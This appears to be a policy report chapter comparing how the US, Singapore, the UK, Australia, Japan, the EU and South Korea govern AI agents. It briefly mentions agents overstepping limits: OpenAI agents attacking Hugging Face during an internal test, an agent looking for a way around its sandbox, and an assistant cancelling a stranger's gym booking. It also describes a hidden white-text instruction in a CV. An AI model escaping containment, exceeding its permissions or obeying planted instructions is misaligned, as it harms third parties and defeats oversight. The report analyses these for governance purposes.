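The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI. In its statement, it cited a new Super Intelligence Force, a report on risks that Trump had commissioned from his science advisers, and continued American leadership. A White House official had earlier mentioned coordination problems to The Information. Improving coordination could justify moving officials, but it doesn't explain why the centre stopped publishing.

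### Voluntary standards or legal duties?

The case for industry-led standards is that developers know how their agents work and can change a voluntary practice as soon as the technology changes. The October practices appeared about three months after the break-in at Hugging Face became public, far sooner than a detailed regulation normally would have. The practices anticipate that new technical solutions will keep changing the details. A law that required today's best sandbox design could force companies to keep using it after a better one appeared. Common standards also help agents from different companies work together, which a safety law wouldn't do by itself.

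However, voluntary standards have the least effect on the companies that most need them, those that choose not to follow them and may undercut companies that do. In September Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, but his administration hasn't explained how it will monitor them. The Associated Press contrasts this with car safety, where government researchers crash-test cars, publish the results and set national standards.

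Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. It also proposes legal limits on AI systems that carry out AI research by themselves, with stronger safeguards as their autonomy and abilities grow. Legislation would authorize governments in advance to go further if necessary, for example by restricting a developer's access to computing power.

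Microsoft proposes layers of safeguards for agents, much like those around the purchasing agent. Every agent would have its own identity, an accountable owner, a defined purpose and only the permissions its task needs. Controls outside the model would enforce these limits and keep records that others can verify. High-consequence systems would also need a "safety brake", a tested mechanism under external control that can pause, isolate or shut down unauthorised activity.

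Microsoft's proposal on incidents goes beyond the October practices. Companies would have to report defined critical incidents, but information about near-misses and weaknesses would go through a separate, protected channel. The separation is sensible because a company that fears punishment for near-misses has a reason not to look for them.

Microsoft has its own interests here, since it builds and sells AI and can afford tests that might burden a small competitor. But it wants governments to keep the final authority over requirements and to base them on practices that companies have already developed. Under that approach, the October practices could supply much of the content of a future law.

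According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), members of Congress have put forward three major proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and none had become law by 4 December 2026.

| Proposal | What sets it apart | Status on 4 December 2026 |
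|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards | Revised proposal, not law |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Requires government approval before an advanced model's release | Proposal, not law |
| SAFE AI Act, with one Republican backer | Places government evaluators inside AI companies and makes developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties | Discussion draft, not law |

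The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not begin until July 2028.

Approval before release, the main feature of the MONITOR Act, could keep a dangerous model from reaching customers. But the largest incidents of 2026 happened during developers' own tests, so a check at release might come too late to prevent incidents like them. Evaluators inside the company would be more likely to notice a badly isolated test. The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act comes closest to answering Parnes's objection, since it would give developers a financial reason to prevent harm to outsiders and could help victims recover their losses. A victim would still have to find out which developer's agent was responsible, so liability would work better alongside a duty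 to notify.

Any of these laws would need a regulator that can carry it out. Placing evaluators inside several AI companies would cost far more than CAISI's current budget allows, and a regulator in the Commerce Department could face the same disputes over leadership and political direction. Congress could reduce that risk by fixing the director's term, funding the tests separately and requiring the regulator to publish its results.

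## How do Singapore, the United Kingdom, Australia and Japan guide the use of agents?

Singapore, the United Kingdom, Australia and Japan also rely mainly on advice and voluntary testing, but they direct it at different groups. Singapore's main document is for organisations that deploy agents, while the UK concentrates on the developers of the most advanced models. Australia publishes designs and warnings for engineers. Japan has passed an AI law that imposes no fines.

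### The four parts of Singapore's framework

Singapore announced its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI at Davos on 22 January 2026. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes the country's digital and media industries, wrote it for organisations that build or buy agents. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information, in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), calls it the world's first comprehensive guide to deploying agents responsibly. One of its concerns is that more capable agents will increase automation bias.

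A company that follows the framework first decides whether an agent suits the job. The law firm CMS, in *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, lists factors to consider, such as whether the agent would have access to sensitive data or outside systems. The purchasing agent would have access to both, so the company would limit its tools and its freedom to act alone, and tie it to a person or department that authorises its actions. These limits work even if nobody recognises a suspicious invoice, so they are a sensible starting point for a company with little experience of agents.

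The next part makes people accountable for the agent. Managers set out who is responsible for what, both within the company and between it and suppliers such as the model's developer. They also define the checkpoints at which the agent must stop for approval. According to CMS, human involvement should increase with the complexity of the task, but the company should also consider how hard an action is to undo. Paying €4,800 into a new account is one of the purchasing agent's simplest tasks, but it should be a checkpoint because it is also one of the hardest to undo.

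The technical part covers the agent before, during and after deployment. Before deployment, testers check whether the agent completes its task, follows company policy, calls its tools correctly and copes with difficult conditions. An agent that pays the fraudster, for example, may complete its task and call the payment tool correctly, and fail only the policy test. The company then introduces the agent gradually, limits it to approved outside services, and keeps testing and monitoring it. When the framework came out, IMDA was still developing guidelines for testing agents, based on an earlier starter kit for applications built on language models.

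The last part concerns the people who use the agent or deal with it. Suppliers should know that they are dealing with an agent, what its limits are and how to reach a person responsible for it. Employees who use the agent need training in its common failures. A human contact may be the most useful of these measures for an honest supplier whose payment the harness has held.

### The May 2026 update and the OpenClaw case

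IMDA calls the framework a living document and asked readers for comments and case studies. More than 60 organisations responded, according to Apolitical, a learning platform for public servants. In May 2026, IMDA released version 1.5, which added more than ten examples of real deployments from government and industry. A partner at the law firm Rajah & Tann contributed some of the new material. According to the firm's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*, the additions show organisations how others have put the recommendations into practice.

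These examples help a company that accepts the advice but doesn't know where to start. They are weaker evidence that the advice works. IMDA had asked for cases that demonstrate responsible deployment, so a company whose agent had caused damage had little reason to submit a case. The update also appeared two months before the break-in at Hugging Face, when few people had seen an agent deliberately look for a way around its limits.

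IMDA also published a case study on OpenClaw, the personal assistant program that Andrew used to book his gym class. MLex's *Singapore uses OpenClaw case study to signal AI governance risks* reports that IMDA used the case study to show how the framework can apply to autonomous agents. The gym booking became public about three months later, and it is a practical example for trying out the four parts.

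Limits on the agent's tools could have prevented the harm. If the harness had let the agent make and cancel bookings only in Andrew's name, the missing permission check in the gym's software would not have mattered. But this limit takes work to build, because an assistant that can use any website doesn't have a separate permission for each button.

A checkpoint before every cancellation would also have worked if Andrew had read the request. Testing would probably have helped less, since few people would have thought to test whether the agent cancels strangers' classes. The agent told Andrew at once, so monitoring could hardly have been faster, but by then the agent couldn't restore the booking. Training in the general risks of agents seems unlikely to have prevented the cancellation, since Andrew already worked in the AI industry.

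Two of the people involved are also hard to fit into the framework. IMDA addresses organisations, but Andrew was a private individual running an agent for himself. The advice on transparency and training is for people who use or deal with an agent, and the gym member who lost the booking had done neither.

### What the framework leaves to existing law

Companies face no penalty for ignoring the framework, but they can be penalized under other laws. If the purchasing agent leaks personal details, for example, Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act applies to the company just as it would if an employee had leaked them. Fines under the act can reach 10% of a large company's annual turnover in Singapore.

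Contract law is less settled. In 2017 a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, led automated programs to trade at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2, the trading firm that had profited from them, sued. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal held that Quoine had broken its contract. To decide whether B2C2 had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake, the judges looked at what its programmer had known, because the program could do only what the programmer had written into it.

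An AI agent chooses its own steps, so the programmer's knowledge would be much less useful to a court trying to work out why the agent had agreed to a particular deal. The framework advises naming an accountable person, which would give the court a starting point but doesn't determine who bears the loss.

### What the UK's AI Security Institute tests

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation within the British government's science and technology department. The House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026) describes AISI's primary role as testing new types of models for potentially harmful capabilities before and after release. The institute also studies how well safeguards work and how AI affects people, including how models persuade them.

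Some of this work doesn't depend on a developer's permission, because anyone can download an open-weight model. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. With the shorter gap, if AISI found in January that a closed model was dangerously good at hacking, a similar open model could become available to download between May and August. That would give companies and ministers a few months to prepare, even if AISI had no influence over either release.

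Testing a closed model before release requires the developer's cooperation. Leading developers agreed to such tests at a summit in Britain in November 2023. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, however, a House of Commons committee found in 2024 that AISI had been unable to get access to some developers' models. The committee wanted the next government to identify any developers that had refused. AISI has since expanded its collaboration with Google DeepMind under a research agreement.

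AISI still can't compel a developer to provide a model, report an incident or delay a release. One argument for this arrangement is that a developer may show more to a research partner than to an inspector who can fine it. But a developer has the strongest reason to withhold a model when it expects a bad result, which is when an outside test would be most valuable. Even if AISI tested the model thoroughly, a British company would still have to test its own purchasing agent.

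### The ten gaps in *Guardrails for growth*

MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee began taking evidence on these problems on 13 October 2026. The committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes the first hearing. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic said they had left over safety concerns, and the MPs put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. AISI and senior officials appeared last.

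The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's first report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), followed five weeks later. It praises AISI's work but finds that the UK has no legislative framework for the safety of the most advanced AI. The report identifies ten gaps, which the table illustrates with incidents and examples from elsewhere.

| Gap | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms and risks | Each developer decides for itself how much danger is too much |
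| No legal power to get access to models | AISI can test a closed model before release only if the developer agrees |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Anthropic and Irregular both wrongly believed that their test machines were offline |
| Too little control over internal use, training and containment | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test |
| No duty to produce safety evidence before release | Most developers of leading agents publish no results from their own safety tests |
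| No mandatory reporting of incidents | The public depends on developers to disclose what their agents did |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | AISI can warn that a model is dangerous but can't keep it off the market |
| Too few safeguards for irreversible release | Nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them |
| Inadequate liability and redress | A victim may not be able to recover its losses |
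| Too little protection for whistleblowers | Employees may be the only people who know that a test went wrong |

The committee makes recommendations on each gap and sets out five approaches that it thinks may all be necessary:

- targeted laws and regulations for known risks;
- a legal duty on developers to prevent harm;
- a set of digital rights, with remedies for people whose rights are violated;
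- criminal penalties for misusing models to cause harm;
- international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety.

It wants the government to publish a strategy explaining how existing, proposed and new laws would work together.

The duty to prevent harm resembles the "general duty clause" that American workplace regulators use when their detailed rules are out of date. The duty would still apply when agents found a new way out of a sandbox. However, a developer might not learn what it required until a court ruled on an accident, so the other powers are still needed. The right to test a model, for example, makes it possible to find a danger before anyone is hurt.

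Enforcement would be difficult because, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledges, American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models. Parliament could make access to the British market conditional on testing. That might persuade a company with many British customers to comply, but it would have little effect on a developer that releases its weights freely. The condition would also be hard to apply to a model that a foreign developer uses only internally, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

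The committee argues that stronger rules would help the economy, because people won't adopt AI widely unless they trust it. Using OECD estimates, it puts the possible gain at up to £38 billion in extra output a year, though the lowest estimate would give about £12 billion. The link between regulation and trust is plausible, but these figures measure what AI might add to productivity, not how much of that depends on new safety laws.

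Responsibility for harm is also a problem for deployers. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that the relevant British law was patchy and that no single body coordinated it. The committee also found that powerful developers could too easily pass liability to the firms that deploy their systems. A deployer might therefore have to pay for a fault in the model that only the developer could have found or repaired.

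### The British government's position

The Labour Party's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation of the most powerful AI models, but according to Rough, the government had not introduced it by October 2026. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers powers to make AI safety regulations, but they had not used these powers by then. The powers relate particularly to illegal content that AI generates, so they seem poorly suited to an agent that breaks into a server.

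In May, when an MP challenged the reliance on voluntary commitments, the minister pointed to those powers and to existing regulations that apply where AI is used, according to Westminster Brief. In September, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government did not consider a ban the right approach. A week later, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), told the committee's chair that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

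The government's tone changed at the end of November. AISI's two directors briefed the prime minister on the growing risks in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Burnham read out parts of the letter at a hearing, and Byrne (2026) published a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The directors warned that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They stressed that they were highly uncertain about this.

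Burnham responded with four guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham wants other countries to agree to a "Manchester Compact" on AI when the UK chairs the G20 in 2027. AISI is to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

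Byrne, who chairs the committee, told Burnham that these principles echoed its report. The two overlap on incident reporting and independent checks, and Burnham suggested that the experts might work inside the developers' laboratories. The main disagreement is over whether to compel companies. The committee regards the lack of legal powers as a gap, whereas the government has so far asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with testing. The first guardrail also leaves open who would step in if a developer wanted to continue and AISI thought it should stop.

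Byrne raised this problem at the hearing. He said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how it uses AI to keep AI safe, and he asked whether developers would really accept the principles. Burnham replied that he had spoken to leading developers and that some people in the industry were calling for intervention. Their support would make a law easier to pass, but it doesn't guarantee that a developer will cooperate when a test threatens a valuable product.

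The government is doing more on cyber security. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and would extend the rules to data centres and firms that manage other companies' IT. This could reveal an attack by an agent on a hospital or a power company, but the agent's developer would not necessarily have to report what it had done. The deadline also would not help while an attack goes unnoticed, as the break-in of April 2026 did until Anthropic found it three months later.

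The latest budget added £500 million for testing advanced AI, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. After the summer's incidents, the government also announced a team to respond to incidents involving agents. Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI, which could decide whether to legislate on any of the ten gaps.

### Australia

Australia announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2025, two years after Britain's. The institute tests and monitors advanced AI and advises the government and existing regulators, which still enforce the law. In its National AI Plan, released a week after the announcement, the government set aside an earlier proposal for mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI and relied mainly on existing laws, such as privacy and consumer protection laws. The report on groups of agents by Reid and colleagues is one example of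 how the institute can help regulators, who may know privacy law well but know little about how agents fail when they work together.

CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, works on the engineering side of assurance. In *Agent Design Pattern Catalogue* (2024), Liu, Lo and colleagues collected 18 reusable designs for agents and explained the benefits and drawbacks of each. An engineer could use the catalogue to choose a structure for the purchasing agent before writing any code. One design has several agents vote on an answer, but later evidence that AI models share many of their mistakes makes this design look weaker.

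Another CSIRO team applied the Swiss cheese model to agents. *Designing Multi-layered Runtime Guardrails for Foundation Model Based Agents* (2024), by Shamsujjoha, Lu and colleagues, arranges runtime checks by the quality they protect, the stage at which they run and the part of the agent they examine. For the invoice, one check might look for hidden instructions in the incoming text, another might examine the agent's plan, and a third might compare account numbers before payment. This arrangement is a good way to spot a stage with no check. But the design comes from a review of published research, so a company would still have to measure how often its own checks miss the same action.

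The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the most direct advice to organisations that use agents. It led the joint guidance of April 2026, which recommends keeping agents to low-risk tasks. Its parent agency also gave advice through its notice about the gym booking. Most gym owners will never read a long document on agents, but a quick warning about a real booking system can show them why their own software should check who is cancelling.

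### Japan

Japan's AI Safety Institute, founded in February 2024, brings together several ministries and agencies and mainly produces methods that companies can use themselves. Its guide to evaluating AI safety lists ten things to check, including harmful output, privacy, security and robustness. A companion guide to red teaming covers how a company can plan and carry out an attack on its own system, then fix the weaknesses it finds. The guides give the institute no power over companies, which decide what to do with the results.

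Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, which two ministries first published in 2024, divide responsibility among developers, providers and business users. A developer builds the model, a provider turns it into a product or service, and a business user uses that product or service in its work. A company that bought a finished agent would be a business user, and would need to use the agent as the provider intended and supervise the results. If the company built an agent for other firms, it would also take on a provider's responsibilities, such as explaining the agent's limits and monitoring it after release.

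This division works less well when users can change an agent substantially. A provider might test an agent that can only read invoices, and a customer might then connect it to a bank account. The provider may not know about the connection, and the customer may assume the original tests still apply. The two firms would need to agree in their contract who tests the agent after such a change.

Japan also has a law, the AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025. It mainly aims to encourage the development and use of AI. The act created an AI strategy headquarters led by the prime minister and requires businesses to cooperate with the government's AI measures. The government can also study cases in which AI has violated people's rights and give the businesses involved guidance and advice.

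Japan's AI Promotion Act sets no fines. Japanese companies often follow official guidance anyway, partly because they want good relations with the ministries that oversee them, but the Administrative Procedure Act forbids officials to punish a company for declining to follow it. The AI Promotion Act therefore gives the government a clearer basis for asking questions than guidelines alone would, but no strong response if a company refuses to answer. Penalties would have to come from other laws, such as those on personal data or unauthorised access to computers.

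### How tests and advice reach a working agent

The four countries' institutions affect different stages of an agent's development and use:

| Country | Main route into practice | What happens if a company declines |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Deployers adapt the framework and copy examples from other organisations | Nothing under the framework; other laws still apply |
| United Kingdom | AISI gives developers its test results and briefs ministers | AISI can't compel access or delay a release |
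| Australia | Engineers use CSIRO's designs, and organisations follow security advice | Existing regulators can act if a company breaks another law |
| Japan | Companies test their own systems and follow ministries' guidance | The government can advise but can't impose a fine under the AI Promotion Act |

The British approach can affect the most people at once. If AISI persuades a developer to fix a model, every company that uses the model benefits, even those that have never heard of AISI. But the public can't easily tell how often this happens, because a developer may fix a weakness privately before release. Singapore's published cases are easier for outsiders to examine, though each covers only one deployment and other companies have to choose to follow its example.

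A company can also use advice from more than one country. The British purchasing company could use Singapore's framework to set its checkpoints, CSIRO's designs to arrange its runtime checks and Japan's guide to plan a mock attack, though it would still have to pay for the work.

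## What do the laws of the European Union and South Korea require?

The European Union and South Korea have passed general AI laws that bind companies, with fines for some breaches. Neither law would do much about the purchasing agent's €4,800 invoice. The strictest European duties protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, so *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) treats an invoice-processing agent as high-risk only if it also assesses creditworthiness. Screening job applicants is on the EU's list of high-risk uses, so an agent that does this is a better example of what the law requires.

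### How the EU's AI Act reaches agents

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 without defining "agent". The Act regulates AI systems, meaning machine-based systems that work with some autonomy and infer from their input how to produce outputs that can influence their surroundings. Nannini and colleagues find that an agent meets every part of this definition. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems* that the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, agrees that the Act covers agents. But the European Commission, the EU's executive, calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary".

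The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model. The AI Act therefore treats the model and the agent separately. If a software firm builds a hiring agent on a model from OpenAI, OpenAI is responsible for the model and the firm is responsible for the agent.

Developers of general-purpose models must document them and give information to the companies that build on them. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, including by adversarial testing, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) studied places that host no leading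 AI developer and found that only the EU has a binding duty on developers to evaluate models.

However, the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it is unclear how far it would apply to internal tests like OpenAI's.

Transparency duties apply to many agents, whatever their level of risk. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design interactive AI systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* notes that the Commission's guidance lists agents as an example of such systems. A hiring agent that interviews applicants by chat would have to identify itself as AI.

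The heaviest duties apply to high-risk uses. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two categories of high-risk AI. The first is AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, that need an outside safety assessment. The second is AI for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment.

The law firm Arthur Cox reports that under the draft guidelines, authorities would assess complex and agentic systems as a whole, so a provider couldn't avoid the rules by dividing a hiring agent into a CV reader, a ranking tool and an email writer. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, explains that under the draft, a recruitment tool can be high-risk even when a person makes the final decision, if the tool materially influences that decision.

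### The high-risk duties, applied to a hiring agent

Suppose an employer receives 2,000 applications for 10 jobs. Its AI agent reads the CVs, questions applicants by chat, ranks them, proposes 50 for interview and sends rejections to the other 1,950. Most of the legal duties fall on the provider, the company that developed the agent and sells it under its own name. The employer is the deployer and has fewer duties.

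Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the agent's lifecycle. The provider must identify foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and test the agent against metrics and thresholds set beforehand. It should remove risks through design where it can, add controls for the risks that remain, and then inform and train deployers. For the hiring agent, the main risk is unfair rejection. The provider could remove names and photographs before the agent reads a CV, then test whether the agent still scores women lower than equally qualified men.

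Article 12 requires the agent to record events automatically. A useful log would show which version of the model read each CV, what the agent asked the applicant and who approved the rejection. The employer must keep any logs it controls for at least six months. That evidence could be deleted before an applicant complains, so the employer would be wise to keep the logs until the deadline for bringing a discrimination claim has passed.

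Article 14 requires the provider to design the agent so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must match the agent's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build them into the agent or specify them for the deployer to carry out.

| What the design must let a person do | What it could mean for the hiring agent |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice anomalies | The recruiter knows that the agent handles foreign qualifications badly and can see a sudden rise in rejections |
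| Stay aware of automation bias | The screen shows the CV before it shows the agent's score |
| Interpret the output correctly | The recruiter knows that a score of 80 is not an 80% chance of doing the job well |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | The recruiter can put a rejected applicant back on the list |
| Intervene or stop the system safely | One control holds every unsent email |

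The employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but the law doesn't limit how many decisions one person may supervise. At five minutes each, checking all 1,950 rejections would take more than 160 hours. If the recruiter looks only at the 50 people the agent proposes, the recruiter makes every hiring decision but reviews none of the rejections.

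Checking a sample of the rejections would help. Suppose the agent has wrongly rejected 39 of the 1,950 people, or 2%. A recruiter who carefully checks 100 random rejections, which takes about eight hours, has roughly an 87% chance of finding at least one mistake. But the sample will contain only about two of the 39. The recruiter has to treat those two as evidence of a wider fault and hold the remaining emails, because correcting only those two would leave about 37 people wrongly rejected. Naming automation bias in the law doesn't prevent it, since people in the experiments often missed problems they had been warned about.

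Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Accuracy is hard to define for hiring, because nobody learns how rejected applicants would have done in the job. If the provider measures accuracy by agreement with recruiters' past choices, an agent can score well by copying their prejudices. Robustness is easier to test, for example by checking that the same CV gets the same score in a different file format.

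The cybersecurity duty covers attempts by outsiders to manipulate the agent. For example, an applicant could use white text on a white page to hide an instruction telling the agent to rank them first. Training may help the model ignore the instruction, but Nannini and colleagues argue that limits on an agent's privileges belong outside the model. A harness that stops the agent from changing other applicants' records would limit the damage, but it wouldn't prevent an undeserved high score.

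The provider of a hiring agent checks its own compliance with all of these requirements. Among the uses in Annex III, only some biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may need an outside body to assess them before sale. The provider must keep technical documentation that a regulator can demand, but the regulator might not look at it until something has gone wrong.

### What harmonised standards add

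Phrases such as "appropriate accuracy" and "effective oversight" leave a provider unsure what the law requires. Harmonised standards are meant to turn them into engineering requirements. The Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write a standard, their experts draft it, and national members comment and vote. The Commission then reviews the standard and, if it accurately reflects the law, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* sets out.

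From then on, a provider that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity. Authorities must assume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they have evidence that it doesn't. A provider can still comply in another way if it can justify its approach.

| Standard | What it covers | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management (Article 17) | Adopted in July 2026; Official Journal reference in October 2026 |
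| prEN 18228 | Risk management (Article 9) | Working draft in early 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logs, transparency and human oversight (Articles 12–14) | Working draft in early 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | Working draft in early 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity (Article 15) | Out for comment in May 2026; publication planned for January 2027 |

The first standard to be finished, EN 18286, helps modestly with layered assurance. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), it gives organisations a framework for governance, documentation and control throughout an AI system's life. A provider that follows it can show that it has a procedure for testing human oversight, but would need the oversight standard for a presumption that the oversight itself meets Article 14.

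CEN and CENELEC had aimed to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. Going by the publication date listed in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, the cybersecurity standard has missed the 2026 target. The Commission's review then takes more time. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* shows about three months between the adoption of EN 18286 and its legal effect. At the same pace, the cybersecurity standard would take legal effect in April 2027.

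Until then, the provider of the hiring agent has to design the agent's oversight and security from the text of the Act. It may have to rebuild them if the final standard differs, and regulators in two countries may read the same article differently. A large company can more easily pay the lawyers and engineers this requires than a start-up can.

Finished standards may also miss what is new about agents. Nannini and colleagues cite a report in which The Future Society, a non-profit, predicted that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". Nannini and colleagues are more hopeful, because the people writing the standards have recognised that agents need particular attention. But research classifying attacks on agents came too late for the early cybersecurity drafts. If the published version leaves out an important attack, a provider could ignore it and still have the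 presumption of conformity.

### The dates now in force

The delays led the EU to postpone the high-risk duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, states that late standards and late preparation by national authorities made compliance more burdensome than expected. It took effect in July, days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun.

| Date | What starts to apply |
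|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses, and a duty to support staff's understanding of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, and the Commission's power to enforce the rules on models |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, including recruitment |
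| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

Job applicants therefore have to wait 16 months longer for the Act's main protections. Until then, discrimination law still protects them, and the EU's data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people.

Some agents will be exempt for longer. If a provider puts a hiring agent on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties won't apply until the agent's design changes significantly. Systems that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. This spares companies from reassessing old products, but it also gives providers a reason not to improve them. Replacing an outdated model with one that resists hidden instructions better might count as a significant change, and the provider would then have to meet every requirement.

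The Digital Omnibus also strengthens enforcement. The AI Office, part of the Commission, will supervise most agents whose model and system come from the same company or group. It can enter business premises, copy records and order a company to give it access to an AI system. If a company refuses to cooperate, daily penalties can reach 5% of its average daily turnover. National authorities supervise the employer and also a small firm that builds its hiring agent on another company's model. Breaching the high-risk duties can cost a large company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

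### Can a law built on assessment before sale cover a changing agent?

A provider assesses a hiring agent before selling it, but the agent's behavior may change afterward. Suppose the agent keeps notes on recruiters' corrections to learn their preferences. Recruiters often pass over people with career gaps, many of whom are mothers, and after six months the agent has begun to score such people lower. Nobody has changed the software, but the agent now discriminates in a way that the original assessment did not cover.

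The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider didn't plan for in its first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A provider can apply this test to a new tool because somebody has to connect it, but gradual change in behaviour has no obvious starting point. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. They also summarise earlier legal research that found a wider mismatch between the Act, which assumes separate products, stable risks and fixed roles, and agents, which adapt, delegate and work through other companies' tools.

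One reply is that the Act's duties continue after the sale. Risk management continues throughout the agent's life, logs must help people detect new risks, and the provider must monitor the agent in use and report serious incidents. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, though that leaves providers only three months to use it before the recruitment duties start.

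A provider can also plan for change. In its first assessment, it could allow the agent to learn the format of a recruiter's notes but not to change how it weighs qualifications, and the harness could enforce a fixed list of tools. The provider could then test for drift every month with two matched sets of 500 applications, one with career gaps and one without. If the agent shortlists 30% of one set and 22% of the other, the difference of eight percentage points exceeds the margin of error of about five and a half, and the provider would have good reason to stop the agent and investigate. These tests catch only the kinds of drift that someone thought to test for, but they are much better than relying on a year-old assessment.

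The strictest reply is that the conclusion is right and the law is not at fault, because an agent shouldn't be rejecting job applicants if nobody can trace how its behaviour has changed. This is persuasive for an agent sold for recruitment, but less so for a general office agent, because the law classifies a system mainly by the purpose its provider intended.

If a manager pastes 200 CVs into such an agent and asks for the best ten, the employer has given the agent a high-risk purpose and may take on all the duties of a provider, probably without realising it. The Digital Omnibus requires the original provider to help in such cases by supplying documentation, information about known weaknesses and technical access. But this duty does not apply if the provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the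 employer responsible for an agent that it cannot assess. The employer's safest course is to forbid staff to use general agents for hiring and to block the agent's access to applicants' files.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S et al., 2026) describes the country as combining a comprehensive AI law with policies to develop the industry. The Act covers companies that develop AI or use it to offer products or services. It also applies to foreign companies whose AI affects South Korea's market or users, and the large ones must appoint a representative in the country. AI used only for national defence or security is exempt. Like the EU, South Korea defines AI systems broadly enough to include agents but has no special rules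 for them.

The Act's closest match to the EU's high-risk group is "high-impact" AI, which can seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in listed fields such as energy, health care, lending and hiring. A company must check whether its AI is high-impact and can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm.

The provider of a hiring agent would need a plan for managing risks and another for protecting users. It would also have to be able to explain the agent's results and the main criteria behind them, as far as is technically possible. People must manage and supervise the agent, and the provider must keep documents showing what it did to make the agent safe and reliable. Users must know in advance that the service relies on high-impact AI.

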